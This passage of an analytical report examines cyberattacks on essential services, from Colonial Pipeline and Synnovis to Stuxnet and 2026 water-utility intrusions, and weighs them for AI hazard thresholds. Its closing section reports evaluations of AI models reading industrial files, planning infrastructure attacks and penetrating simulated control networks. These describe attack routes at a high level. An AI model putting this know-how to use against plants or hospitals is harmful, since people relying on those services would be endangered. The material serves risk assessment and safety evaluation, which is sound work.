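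A developer planning tests needs to know that its scenarios should include water, power and hospitals, which it can learn from any of the national lists. It doesn't need to know which individual facilities are designated as critical, so it could test a model against a realistic waterworks without checking whether a government had designated one of that size.

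## Disrupting essential services through ordinary IT

IT-borne disruption is the loss of an essential service through an attack on ordinary office systems. The attack doesn't need to reach any industrial controllers. The 2024 intrusion at American Water falls just outside this definition because only billing stopped.

A pipeline or a hospital is more exposed, because its staff may not be able to work safely without the office systems, or may not know which systems the intruders have reached. Some operators also depend on an outside company's computers, which they cannot protect or repair.

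### Why Colonial Pipeline stopped pumping

On the morning of 7 May 2021, Colonial Pipeline found that a criminal group called DarkSide had encrypted its IT systems and was demanding a ransom. The company's 5,500 miles of pipe carry about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. A control-room supervisor ordered the pipeline shut down, and it stayed shut until the afternoon of 12 May.

A month later, Joseph Blount, the chief executive, told senators that even a 1% chance that the intruders had reached the operational technology (OT) justified the shutdown (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Threats to Critical Infrastructure*, 2022). By the time of the hearing, Mandiant, the security firm investigating the attack, had found no evidence that they had reached it.

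Three people briefed on the matter gave CNN a different reason, according to Pipeline Technology Journal's *New Details Are Emerging After The Colonial Pipeline Cyberattack*. They said Colonial stopped the pipeline because the attack had compromised its billing system and it feared it could not work out what customers owed. Both accounts may be partly true. Blount himself said the company had to restore critical IT systems before it could restart safely. His operations team considered running the whole line by hand but decided that repairing the computers would be quicker. Staff ran small sections manually, but many of the people who knew how had retired.

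Senator Josh Hawley said at the hearing that the closure had left nearly 16,000 filling stations without fuel. Some of that shortage came from drivers buying more than they needed. Bussewitz and Tucker (2021) reported in *Ransom paid, fuel is flowing—but the Colonial Pipeline mess will linger* that this caused long queues after the restart.

The attack did not damage the pipeline itself. Colonial kept it under pressure while staff read the gauges on site, which made the restart faster. The office systems took longer to recover, and seven finance systems were only being brought back a month after the attack. The company paid a ransom of $4.4 million in bitcoin, and the Justice Department later recovered most of the coins.

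DarkSide got in through an old remote-access account protected only by a password. A test of a model's skill with industrial controllers would not have measured anything the group did.

### NotPetya

The NotPetya attack of June 2017 spread much further. The attackers hid the malware in an update to accounting software that many Ukrainian companies used. Once inside a network, it copied itself from machine to machine using stolen passwords and a Windows flaw that Microsoft had already patched. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims had no working way to get their files back. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military.

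Maersk, the Danish shipping company, lost the systems it used to book and track containers. Its ships could still sail, but workers at port terminals didn't know what was in the containers or where they should go. The chairman later said the company's staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, and Maersk put its losses at $250 million to $300 million. The White House estimated the worldwide damage at about $10 billion.

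NotPetya also reached Heritage Valley, a hospital group in Pennsylvania. According to a 2020 US indictment of Russian officers, the group lost its cardiology, radiology and surgery systems for about a week and its administrative systems for almost a month. The attackers released the malware through Ukrainian accounting software and were presumably aiming at Ukraine, so a rule based only on the intended target would have missed the hospitals.

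### One supplier, thousands of hospitals

Change Healthcare, owned by the insurer UnitedHealth Group, passes claims, payments and coverage checks between American hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. It processes 15 billion transactions a year and touches one in three patient records, according to the American Hospital Association's *AHA Survey*.

On 12 February 2024 a ransomware group called AlphV used stolen log-in details to enter through a remote-access portal that lacked a second authentication step. The group moved through the network and copied data, then released its ransomware nine days after entering, according to written testimony from UnitedHealth's chief executive reported by Cybersecurity Dive. UnitedHealth had to rebuild the platform from scratch. Hospitals were still feeling the effects when Congress questioned the chief executive on 1 May, according to the American Hospital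 Association (2024).

The American Hospital Association (2024) surveyed hospitals between 9 and 12 March, and nearly 1,000 answered. Of these, 74% reported an effect on direct patient care. More than 80% said the attack had affected their cash flow, and nearly 60% of that group put the effect on revenue at $1 million a day or more. Taken at face value, the answers imply more than $400 million a day across the hospitals that replied. Much of that was probably late payment rather than permanent loss. The association was also lobbying for government help at the time, and badly affected hospitals had more reason to reply.

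The patients and hospitals in this case could not easily have changed their relationship with AlphV's target, and even a hospital with excellent security couldn't send its claims.

Airports had the same problem in September 2025, when ransomware disabled the Collins Aerospace check-in and boarding software that airlines share at Heathrow, Brussels, Berlin and other airports. Staff checked passengers in by hand. Brussels Airport asked airlines to cancel about half of one Monday's departures, and disruption continued for days. Aircraft and air traffic control worked normally. The harm was mostly delay and expense, in contrast to an attack on a laboratory.

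### Blood tests in London

On 3 June 2024, ransomware disabled the computers of Synnovis, which tests blood and other samples for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. The hospital trusts that use it include Guy's and St Thomas' and King's College Hospital.

The laboratory could no longer check whether a donor's blood suited a particular patient, so the two trusts had to give type O blood, which is safe for everyone. Their extra demand contributed to a national shortage. The trusts postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to NHS England's *Latest media statement on Synnovis cyber-attack*. Other laboratories took on some of the testing for about three months, and the blood transfusion systems were among the last to return, in the autumn. Synnovis put its costs at more than £32 million, according to Pharmacy Business' *UK health officials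 say patient's death partially down to cyberattack*.

Counts of patients harmed by the Synnovis cyber attack changed over time. In November 2024 the local health board recorded no cases of severe harm, five of moderate harm and 114 of low harm. Two months later, Digital Health's *Synnovis cyber attack caused two cases of severe patient harm* (2025) reported two severe cases, 11 moderate ones and more than 120 of low harm. A year after the attack, the NHS confirmed nearly 600 incidents, 170 of which had affected patient care. These included one case of severe harm, 14 of moderate harm and 155 of low harm, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Nearly 200 patients harmed in major cyber attack*.

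In June 2025 the trust that runs King's College Hospital said that one patient had died unexpectedly during the attack. Its investigation found that a long wait for a blood test result was among the contributing factors. Claims Journal's *Cyberattack on UK Health Firm Contributed to Patient Death* (2025) called it the first known case in which health officials had publicly confirmed that a cyberattack contributed to a death.

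Confirming that an attack caused a death requires an investigation like this one because hospital patients are already ill. If a patient dies after a doctor waits six hours for a test result, the delay may have caused the death, or the patient may have been beyond help. Looking at single cases will therefore miss many deaths from the attack and could blame it for some it didn't cause.

### Measuring deaths across many attacks

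Researchers can avoid that problem by comparing death rates. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay matched 74 ransomware attacks that affected 163 American hospitals between 2016 and 2021 with claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65.

Their working paper compares attacked hospitals with others in the same state. It excludes the nearest hospitals because they take in patients the attacked hospital turns away. In the first week of an attack, patient numbers fell by 17% to 25%, depending on the department, and 26% fewer emergency patients arrived by ambulance. Revenue from medical imaging fell by 44%. Patient numbers returned to normal within three weeks.

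These changes make deaths hard to compare, since a hospital that diverts ambulances ends up with a different mix of patients. McGlave and colleagues therefore focused on patients who were already in the hospital when staff discovered the attack. Such patients tend to be sicker than average anyway, because sicker patients stay longer and so are more likely to be there on any given day. To correct for this, they measured the same difference at hospitals that had not been attacked and subtracted it.

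The remaining increase in the hospital death rate was 0.77 percentage points, about 21% above the usual rate, or roughly one extra death for every 130 patients in hospital when the attack began. The p-value was 0.07, so if ransomware made no difference, chance alone would produce an increase at least this large about 7% of the time. Researchers conventionally require less than 5%.

The increase was larger, at 1.2 percentage points or 36%, when the team used hospitals that were attacked later as the comparison. It was between 1.28 and 1.87 points in the 31 attacks where news reports mentioned diverted ambulances or delayed care. Among Black patients it was more than two points. The larger effect in the more disruptive attacks is consistent with the disruption causing the deaths.

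The journal version puts the increase at 34% to 38%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). That range is close to the higher of the working paper's two main estimates.

In the working paper, deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital did not rise in either comparison, which complicates the claim that ransomware kills. Some of the extra patients who died in hospital might have died soon afterwards anyway, in which case the attack shortened their lives by days or weeks. Alternatively, the 30-day figure may include so many unrelated deaths that a real effect doesn't show. It isn't clear from the data which explanation is right, and the answer matters a good deal for judging how severe the harm is.

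SecureWorld (2024) reported an estimate that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021, or less than one for each of the 74 attacks. The true number is probably higher, because the claims data cover only one part of Medicare and leave out most younger patients. Even if it were several times higher, the average attack would still fall far below the threshold in California's SB 53 of 50 deaths or serious injuries from a single incident.

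Separate research suggests that recovery can be dangerous too. Security Magazine's *Ransomware, Data Breaches Leading to Increase in Fatal Heart Attacks at Hospitals?* describes a study that found more deaths among heart-attack patients in the months and years after a hospital data breach. The study attributed the increase to hospitals' security changes afterwards, perhaps because extra log-in steps slow doctors down. Research on breaches often includes lost laptops and staff who looked at records without permission, so the finding is weak evidence about ransomware itself. It does suggest that NIST's rule for industrial plants, that security must never impair safety, would also suit an emergency department.

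### A narrow tier and a wide one

A severity tier limited to attacks on operational technology would leave out the attacks on Colonial Pipeline, Change Healthcare, Synnovis and the airports, along with the London death and nearly all the deaths in the Medicare estimate. Anyone who defends such a tier because infrastructure attacks can kill has to explain why it excludes the attacks with the strongest evidence of having caused deaths.

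The boundary between IT and OT is also hard to draw in hospitals. Ransomware at the University of Vermont Medical Center disabled the technology for giving chemotherapy. A patient misses treatment whether an attack disables the infusion pump or the computer that holds the prescription. Under NIST's definition, the pump arguably counts as OT because it is a programmable device that acts on the physical world, but the computer does not.

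A defender of the narrow tier could argue that disruption through IT usually leaves the machinery intact. Colonial's operators chose when to stop the pipeline and kept control of the pressure, and fuel was moving again within a week. An attacker who controls the process can choose a worse moment and may destroy equipment that takes months to replace. This is a good reason to treat direct manipulation as potentially worse, but disruption through IT can also last for months, as it did for patients in London who lost normal laboratory services even though no equipment was damaged.

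Widening the tier to cover every IT attack on an essential service would make it too broad. McGlave and colleagues counted 374 ransomware attacks on American health providers in six years, more than one a week. Many caused little or no disruption. If all of them belonged in the top tier, a model could reach it by helping with ordinary crime, such as writing a convincing email to a dental clinic.

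Setting a minimum loss would exclude most of those attacks, and a list of essential functions would need such a minimum too. Five days without the pipeline that carries 45% of a region's fuel would qualify, and so might months without normal blood testing in six London boroughs. A single hospital that recovers in three weeks while its neighbours take the patients probably would not. This threshold would work well for classifying incidents afterwards.

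It would work less well before release, because the size of these losses depended mostly on the victim, which a developer can't know in advance. NotPetya is the exception, because its reach came largely from how its makers built it to spread, and a developer could test whether a model can build something similar.

### Ransomware is already a crime

Hospitals and police were dealing with ransomware long before AI models could help with it, so a sceptic may ask what an AI hazard definition would add. Britain's section 3ZA offence already covers the loss of an essential service. After the Colonial Pipeline attack, the US Transportation Security Administration ordered pipeline companies to report cyberattacks, appoint a cybersecurity coordinator and check their practices against its advice. A survey of 150 healthcare providers and insurers found that three-quarters of hospitals and health systems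 had increased IT spending. The American Hospital Association's *Providers Boost Cybersecurity Spending in Wake of Change Healthcare Breach* (2024) linked greater attention to security directly to the Change Healthcare attack.

The known entry points also had inexpensive fixes. Colonial and Change Healthcare both left a remote log-in without a second authentication step, and adding one would probably have stopped those intrusions. For any single attack of this kind, the sceptic is mostly right, because restricting an AI model is a poor substitute for securing the log-in. The criminals did not need a model to use a stolen password.

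AI could increase the number of attacks. In ransomware gangs, some members already write the malware and others pay to use it, but somebody still has to explore each victim's network, which took AlphV nine days at Change Healthcare. If a model could do most of that exploration, the same number of criminals could attack more organisations at once. UnitedHealth's chief executive said the company already faced more than 450,000 attempted intrusions a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealth Hack Put Data of One in Three Americans at Risk*. Most attempts fail, so even a small increase in the success rate could lead to many more breaches.

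More attacks could also make each one more harmful. McGlave and colleagues found that nearby hospitals took in nearly all the emergency patients an attacked hospital lost, with no sign of extra deaths among their own patients. But only about 4% of American hospitals suffered an attack in the six years the study covered. If ransomware hit several hospitals in one city in the same week, ambulances would have fewer places to go. During a 2022 attack on the CommonSpirit hospital chain, emergency nurses at one hospital in Washington state reportedly called 911 because they couldn't cope with the number of patients. London's hospitals likewise depended on other laboratories that were still working.

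Nobody has measured this effect, and the growth in attacks can't simply be attributed to AI. Attacks on American health providers more than doubled between 2016 and 2021, before language models were much use to criminals. An estimate of what a model adds would have to start from that rising trend and allow for limits that better hacking doesn't remove, such as how many ransoms a gang can negotiate and how many victims will pay.

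A threshold for scale, like the one in OpenAI's High tier, would cover an increase in the number of attacks without mentioning infrastructure. SB 53's test would miss that increase because it applies to each incident separately. If a model doubled the 2016–2021 rate of hospital attacks and each remained as deadly as before, the Medicare estimate implies roughly seven to 11 extra deaths a year, spread over about a dozen attacks.

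## Manipulating an industrial process directly

Direct process manipulation means changing what industrial equipment does by commanding or altering its control system. An intruder who raises the chlorine dose at a waterworks has done this, but one who only copies the chlorine settings or encrypts the billing records has not.

To cause damage this way, an attacker has to reach the control network, communicate with the controller and change something the process depends on. The change then has to harm a machine, a product or a person before the automatic controls, safety equipment or staff correct it. Failure at any stage usually ends the attack or limits it to a nuisance.

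### What stops an attacker at each stage

Separating networks and requiring a second authentication step for remote access can keep an intruder away from the controls, unless the controller is connected directly to the internet.

The controller then has to accept what the attacker sends. A password or an unfamiliar protocol may prevent that. Some controllers also have a physical switch that can block reprogramming over the network. US agencies urged operators to use the switch after a campaign against American controllers in spring 2026, according to *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026), a quarterly review by ICS CERT, the industrial security team of the Russian company Kaspersky.

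Choosing what to change is mostly an engineering problem. A controller may hold thousands of stored values whose labels mean little to anyone but the engineer who wrote the program, and changing the wrong one may have no effect.

Even a well-chosen change may not last. The control logic may reverse it on a later scan, an alarm may alert an operator, or a safety instrumented system may shut the equipment off. Physical reserves can also limit the harm. A full water tower keeps the taps running for hours after a pump stops, and a power grid has spare generators.

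An attacker who only wants to stop a process needs much less than this. Engineers design plants to shut down when something looks wrong, and a shutdown that saves the equipment still interrupts the service. People discussing "physical attacks" often miss that interrupting a service takes less skill than wrecking a plant.

### Stuxnet, Ukraine and Triton

Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, met every condition. The malware targeted the controllers at Iran's Natanz plant, where centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. It changed the centrifuges' speed while operators saw normal readings. Outside analysts estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 machines around the end of 2009, though they disagree about how much this delayed the nuclear programme.

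The attack took extensive preparation. The control network had no internet connection, so the malware apparently came in on removable drives or contractors' equipment. It infected a great many computers, but it checked for one particular arrangement of machinery and left other plants' processes alone. Press reports said the United States and Israel built it and tested it on replica centrifuges. Neither government has acknowledged this.

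The attackers who blacked out parts of western and central Ukraine on 23 December 2015 needed far less knowledge of the process. After months inside the networks of three regional electricity companies, they used the operators' own control software to open circuit breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. They also disabled equipment that engineers would have used to restore power remotely.

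Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. The companies' control centres took months to return to normal. Anyone who can read an operator's screen knows roughly what opening a breaker does, so the hard part of this attack was getting in and coordinating it.

A year later, attackers cut power to part of Kyiv with malware that could send commands to grid equipment by itself. Building it took more specialised knowledge than working an operator's screen, yet the outage lasted only about an hour. Dragos, an American industrial security firm, later concluded that the attackers had also tried and failed to disable protective equipment, so that restoring the power could cause lasting damage.

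In 2017 the Triton malware reached the controllers of the safety instrumented system at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Investigators believe the intruders were in the company's networks for almost a year before they got to the safety system. An error in the attack caused the safety controllers to shut down the plant. Nobody was hurt, and the investigation that followed uncovered the malware.

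The harm from Triton was lost production. It is considered one of the most dangerous attacks on record because, if the malware had worked, it could have disabled the safety controllers that protect the plant against an explosion or a toxic release. It is not publicly known whether the attackers planned to cause one. Triton would rank well below the Colonial Pipeline shutdown in a severity rating based on losses, but above it in one based on risk.

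### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, in snow and freezing weather, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. CERT Polska, Poland's national incident response team, compares the attacks to arson in its *Energy Sector Incident Report*.

At the wind and solar farms, the attackers damaged controllers in the substations that connect the farms to the grid. Many of the devices still had their factory passwords. The grid companies could no longer monitor or control the sites, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska judged that the attackers had enough access to disrupt generation as well. Even if all 30 farms had stopped, the Polish grid would have remained stable.

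The attack on the large heat plant took much longer to prepare. Suspicious activity began there in March 2025, and the intruders focused particularly on the industrial automation systems. When they launched malware to destroy the plant's data, security software blocked it, and the heat stayed on. The attack had less physical effect than those on the wind farms, where intruders used factory passwords.

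An attack on a smaller heat and power plant, which serves 50,000 residents, got further. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) first disclosed it in August. The attackers stopped a steam turbine and the plant's process water treatment system. Operators responded quickly, the outage was short, and residents kept their heating.

Investigators took more than three months to work out that the attackers had got in through a private mobile data network, the kind companies use to connect remote equipment. The network was misconfigured so that any device on it could communicate with the others, though an engineer might reasonably have thought it was closed to outsiders. CERT Polska believes this was the first real-world attack of this kind and found that the same configuration was common in Poland.

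### The refrigeration plant

The clearest recent case of lasting damage is an attack on an Israeli food producer. Cooling Post's *Cyber attacker targets refrigeration plant* reports that refrigeration engineers went to the plant in May 2026 because temperatures were rising, and found that somebody had reprogrammed the controllers and destroyed the compressors. Profero, the security firm that responded to the attack, blamed a group called Cyber Isnaad Front, which it described as directed by the Iranian state.

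The intruder erased the controller's configuration and set valves so that liquid carbon dioxide flowed into the compressors, which are built to handle gas. Restoring the configuration took several days. The plant could not get identical compressors, so engineers had to redesign much of the system and refill it, which took most of a week. The intruder had also changed the login details, which locked the operators out.

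In a second case, the same group changed refrigeration settings along with the alarm and protection limits that should have warned staff. Employees noticed and stopped the attack. Kaspersky ICS CERT notes that the products would otherwise have spoiled.

Neither case threatened a public service. Many critical infrastructure laws would probably not cover the victim, and the loss was presumably small compared with a week of fuel shortages. But the attack showed more skill at manipulating a process than most attacks on power and water companies, and the same skill would work against cold stores that hold medicines or a city's food.

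### Is process knowledge the scarce ingredient?

Kaspersky ICS CERT found that an unusual number of publications about attacks on industrial control systems appeared in the second quarter of 2026. It called the efforts of most attackers "either timid, lazy, or clumsy". The exception was the refrigeration attack, in which the attackers understood how such systems work and where their safety protections are weak.

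Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* draws a stronger conclusion from the same review. It argues that sending a command to a controller has been easy for years, but that few of the many people who want to wreck a plant have worked in the industry long enough to know what the command will do to the machinery.

Scanning data supports the first half of that argument, that many people can reach a controller and read from it. Kaspersky ICS CERT reports that between September and November 2025, the security company Cato Networks counted more than 235,000 requests to read data from industrial controllers exposed to the internet. It counted just over 3,000 attempts to write data to them, all from a single source. The counts don't show why so few people tried to write data, and nobody assessed whether the attempts had any effect.

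The argument also relies on two pieces of malware, which turn out to be weaker evidence than the refrigeration plant.

The ZionSiphon malware was aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants. The sample first appeared on 29 June 2025, days after a war between Israel and Iran, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Detect ZionSiphon Malware* (2026). Its code contains functions for raising chlorine and pressure. But the security firm Darktrace found that a mistake in its check for whether a computer is in Israel makes the malware delete itself instead of attacking. Its support for the protocols that controllers use is also unfinished.

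Even without the mistake, the code might not have done much. Its chlorine function only adds a block of text to a configuration file. DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* found that such changes may not affect the real process in most plants. The code names several Israeli plants and uses water treatment terms, so its developers knew something about their targets, but they lacked a way to turn that knowledge into control of a pump.

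ZionSiphon therefore failed for two reasons. The failed location check was an ordinary programming error that a better programmer could have fixed without knowing anything about water. The ineffective chlorine function is better evidence for the process-knowledge argument. Perhaps nobody meant to use this version. DomainTools asks in the title of its analysis whether ZionSiphon was a first attempt, psychological warfare or both.

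The other piece of malware, fast16, is much older. The research group SentinelLabs discovered it in 2026, but its main components date from 2005, at least five years before researchers found Stuxnet. It spread through ordinary Windows networks and introduced small errors into the results of engineering simulation software. According to SecurityWeek, it also infected other machines on the same network, which prevented engineers from finding the errors by repeating the calculation on another computer.

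Symantec, another security company, found that the tampering began only when engineers simulated explosions or compression at densities that uranium or plutonium would reach inside an imploding bomb. The software then understated the pressure. Whoever designed the tampering understood nuclear weapon design well enough to target only the relevant calculations.

That is extraordinary process knowledge, but fast16 never touched a controller. Under the definitions used for industrial attacks, it therefore counts as an attack on ordinary IT, even though it was presumably meant to spoil a physical device. Kaspersky ICS CERT infers from the successive versions that somebody used it in practice, which seems likely, but there is no public account of what it achieved. The case shows that a well-funded team could acquire this expertise two decades ago, but it doesn't establish that a lack of expertise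 is what holds other attackers back.

Motive could also explain why destructive attacks are rare. In TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*, the analyst Paddy Harrington argues that criminals want money and that hurting people is bad for business. Governments may hold back because they fear retaliation. If so, some groups already know how to wreck a plant and are waiting for a reason. Dragos reports that several groups have moved from exploring industrial networks to mapping how processes are controlled, and interprets this as preparation to act.

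Attackers can also steal the knowledge from the victim. In the spring 2026 campaign, they took project files from American controllers. These files contain the program an engineer wrote for the site, and a patient attacker could study them to learn what each value does. Kaspersky expects AI tools to make up for missing expertise before long. It cites an AI-assisted intrusion at a Mexican water utility, though that intrusion never got into the controls.

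### Damage without much knowledge

The attacks on American water utilities in the summer of 2026 are the evidence hardest to reconcile with the process-knowledge argument. The attackers changed controllers' passwords and network addresses, which takes almost no understanding of water treatment, yet some sites had floods or lost pressure.

In Braham, Minnesota, a town of about 1,700 people, an operator found the treatment plant's pump not working on a Monday morning. NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026) reports that the town drew on a storage tank and asked residents to save water. Workers took manual control and restored the flow in a couple of hours. Clayton County, outside Atlanta, briefly told residents to boil their water after a pump station failed overnight.

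These attacks were shallow but numerous. CISA counted more than 100 exposed systems targeted in the water sector in July 2026 alone (TechRadar, *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*). Sources told CBS News that the attacks had reached at least a dozen states (*At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*). Rob Lee, the head of Dragos, told NPR he couldn't recall "this many targets at once with operational impact". He also knew of victims outside the water sector.

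Most earlier attacks of this kind had done less. CISA's *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* describes how, in November 2023, a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard attacked Israeli-made controllers in several American states and left an anti-Israel message on their screens. The 2026 intruders interrupted some supplies by locking operators out.

Other cases in Kaspersky ICS CERT's companion review, *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity. Q2 2026* (2026), fit the same pattern. In April 2026, a student in Taiwan stopped four high-speed trains by sending a false emergency signal over the railway's radio system. The student had to understand the radios but not the trains, because the trains were designed to brake when they received that signal. An attack on a water utility in Køge, Denmark, burst a main.

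Poland's internal security agency disclosed that intruders breached waterworks in five towns during 2025 and changed how the equipment ran in some of them. The agency considered this a direct risk to the water supply. At American fuel stations, intruders falsified readings from storage tank gauges that had no password, but officials found no physical damage.

Access alone can be enough to interrupt a service, especially at a small site with an exposed controller and few staff. But an attacker without process knowledge can't choose the result. The water intruders affected many sites and caused floods at some, perhaps without knowing in advance which ones would flood.

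The argument that process knowledge is scarce is stronger for attacks that cause lasting damage. Stuxnet and the refrigeration attack destroyed machines, and both required someone who understood those machines. The burst main in Køge may be a counterexample, because too much pressure can damage old pipes even if the attacker doesn't know their limits. A waterworks operator in Vermont told NPR that poisoning a supply remotely might be difficult, but that talking to security experts had made him consider the possibility of a burst pipe.

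Access can also be hard to get. The attackers at Natanz had to cross an air gap, and those at the large Polish heat plant spent months inside its systems without ever affecting the heat supply. At a village pump with an open connection, knowledge of the process is harder to get than access, but at a refinery or a big power station both are hard to get.

### How many attacks, and how long they last

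Waterfall Security Solutions, an Israeli firm that sells protection for industrial networks, counted 57 cyberattacks with physical impact worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget. Probably far fewer involved direct manipulation of an industrial process. Waterfall's earlier annual counts also included factories that stopped because ransomware had hit their office computers.

Kaspersky ICS CERT listed 163 incidents that industrial victims publicly confirmed in the second quarter of 2026. It describes five attacks on control systems in detail, two of them from 2025. Only one, in Taiwan, clearly interrupted a service. At Minot, North Dakota, ransomware on the water plant's SCADA system forced staff to run the plant by hand, but the water stayed on. An attack on a Swedish heat and power plant failed because of the plant's built-in protection.

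The table gives the length of the disruption where it is known.

| Attack | What happened | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | About 225,000 customers lost power | Up to about six hours |
| Ukraine, December 2016 | Part of Kyiv lost power | About an hour |
| Smaller Polish heat and power plant, December 2025 | Turbine and water treatment stopped; heating continued | Short |
| Minot, March 2026 | Water plant ran by hand; supply continued | About 16 hours |
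| Taiwan, April 2026 | Four trains stopped | 48 minutes |
| Israeli food producer, May 2026 | Compressors destroyed | Most of a week to rebuild |
| Braham, July 2026 | Treatment plant's pump stopped | A couple of hours |
| British power plant, July 2026 | Small generator shut down | Four days |

Direct manipulation has so far caused shorter interruptions than the worst IT attacks. Most of these outages lasted hours, while the IT attack on Colonial Pipeline caused five days of disruption and the one on the London laboratory Synnovis caused several months. The outages were shorter mainly because staff could take over by hand and the equipment still worked. The refrigeration plant took longer to recover because its equipment no longer worked.

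The comparison is between small groups of well-known cases and leaves out failed attacks. The obvious omission is Triton, which could have caused an industrial accident. The outage times also leave out the work that followed. Ukraine's electricity companies restored power the same day but ran without full automation for months, and CISA reported that some American utilities had to run by hand for sustained periods.

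Even when an attack stops a plant, little may be known about it, as in the British case. The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026) quotes a government spokesperson who confirmed an incident at a small generator and said the wider energy system was never at risk. The government has not formally attributed the attack, according to The Next Web's *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days*. One specialist told Axios, in *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026), that he had medium confidence in a link with the American water attacks.

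Officials have not said whether the attackers sent commands to the generator or its owner shut it down as a precaution, so the incident may not have been direct manipulation. The shutdown became public only on 22 August, when the Telegraph reported it. SecurityWeek took the delay as a sign that the plant was small and that the authorities wanted little publicity. Other small plants have probably stopped for a few days without anyone outside the company learning that hackers were responsible, so counts of such attacks are probably too low.

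## What tests show about AI skill against industrial systems

An AI model could help an attacker reach a control network, get a controller to accept commands, or keep a process in a harmful state. Researchers had published almost no tests of these skills before 2026. Five groups published results between April and October of that year, with tests ranging from written plans to a moving robotic arm. In each test, the model starts with some stages of the attack already done, so a score means little unless the reader knows which ones.

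### Reading a plant's files and planning an attack

The oldest result comes from an online competition held by Dragos, an industrial security firm, in which teams solve puzzles about attacks on industrial systems. More than 1,000 teams entered in October 2025, and one ran an AI agent called CAI. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) report in *Cybersecurity AI in OT* that CAI solved 32 of the 34 puzzles and came sixth. They work for Alias Robotics, the Spanish company that makes CAI.

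CAI briefly held first place between the seventh and eighth hours, and it kept a high position even though its makers stopped it halfway through the 48-hour competition. It had a lot of help, though. People fetched each puzzle, submitted the answers and guided the agent when needed. The team also took every official hint, and the scores in its comparison leave out the deductions for those hints.

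Nearly two thirds of CAI's points came from examining files, recorded network traffic and program code. In one 400-point puzzle, the answer was stored as readable text in a program file, and CAI found it in about 90 seconds. People investigating an intrusion need these skills as much as intruders do. The puzzles were also static, with no running plant for CAI to disturb.

Alias Robotics also claims a more direct success from before the contest. It says CAI got into a heat pump maker's internet-facing systems and could then change heating settings remotely. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call this work "semi-autonomous" but say in the same sentence that it happened without human intervention, so it is unclear how much people were involved.

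Industrial files are also easy for newer models to read. *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested five models on 81 tasks about digital substations, where networked equipment changes voltage and switches lines in a power grid. Thirty tasks concern configuration files, and a typical one is to count the overcurrent protection functions in a relay's file. Another 30 concern recorded network traffic. GPT-5.1, with no specialised tools, scored 95.7% on the files and 85.0% on the traffic, so unfamiliar vocabulary isn't what stops a model from attacking a substation.

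The cybersecurity company Frenos tested how well ten AI models could plan attacks on simulated industrial systems such as water treatment and electricity distribution, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. The 90% in the headline refers only to the three best commercial models, which produced workable plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the best non-American model succeeded in 36.2% of attempts and the best American one in 5.2%.

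Of the 16,980 tests Frenos counted, 13,884 were single decisions, only 2,520 were attempts at a complete plan, and 576 were simulated runs. The company supplied the information the models worked from. It acknowledged that the models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they didn't have. Unless those plans counted as failures, Frenos used "workable" loosely. Frenos said the study did not show that a model could pick targets or carry out an attack without human direction.

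The company sells security in this field, and because it did not name the models, nobody outside it can check the scores or rerun the tests on the same models. Yeni Şafak presents the open-weight models' low success rates as a difference in safeguards, but a model may fail to write a plan because it can't or because it refuses, and the success rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

### From a foothold to the control network

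The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, built a cyber range called Cooling Tower. The attacker starts with access to a computer inside a company's network and has to get from there to the plant. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the range as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

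Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, failed to finish the range that month, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model got stuck on the sections that involve ordinary IT, so AISI warned that the result does not show it is bad at attacking operational technology.

In May, AISI tested a later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, the first completion by any model. It also finished the institute's simulated corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts, the true success rate on Cooling Tower could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

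The change between April and May matters for hazard definitions because a developer that tested the first version on this range would have recorded a failure, while the model of the same name would have passed a few weeks later. AISI points out that capability can jump without a new release.

Cooling Tower was easy in one important respect, because it had no active defenders. AISI describes its ranges as small, undefended networks to which the model already has access. No security staff try to remove the intruder, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. But the token budget may have held the model back. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and in its April tests Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit.

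Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consulting firm, ran a test in a more realistic setting. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* describes an isolated laboratory in Virginia that stands in for a factory. It has hundreds of IT and industrial devices, including working controllers, a SCADA platform, a motor drive and a robotic arm, arranged in the layered zones of a real plant. The firm told the models the boundaries of each part of the network but gave them no engineering documents or advice on operational technology.

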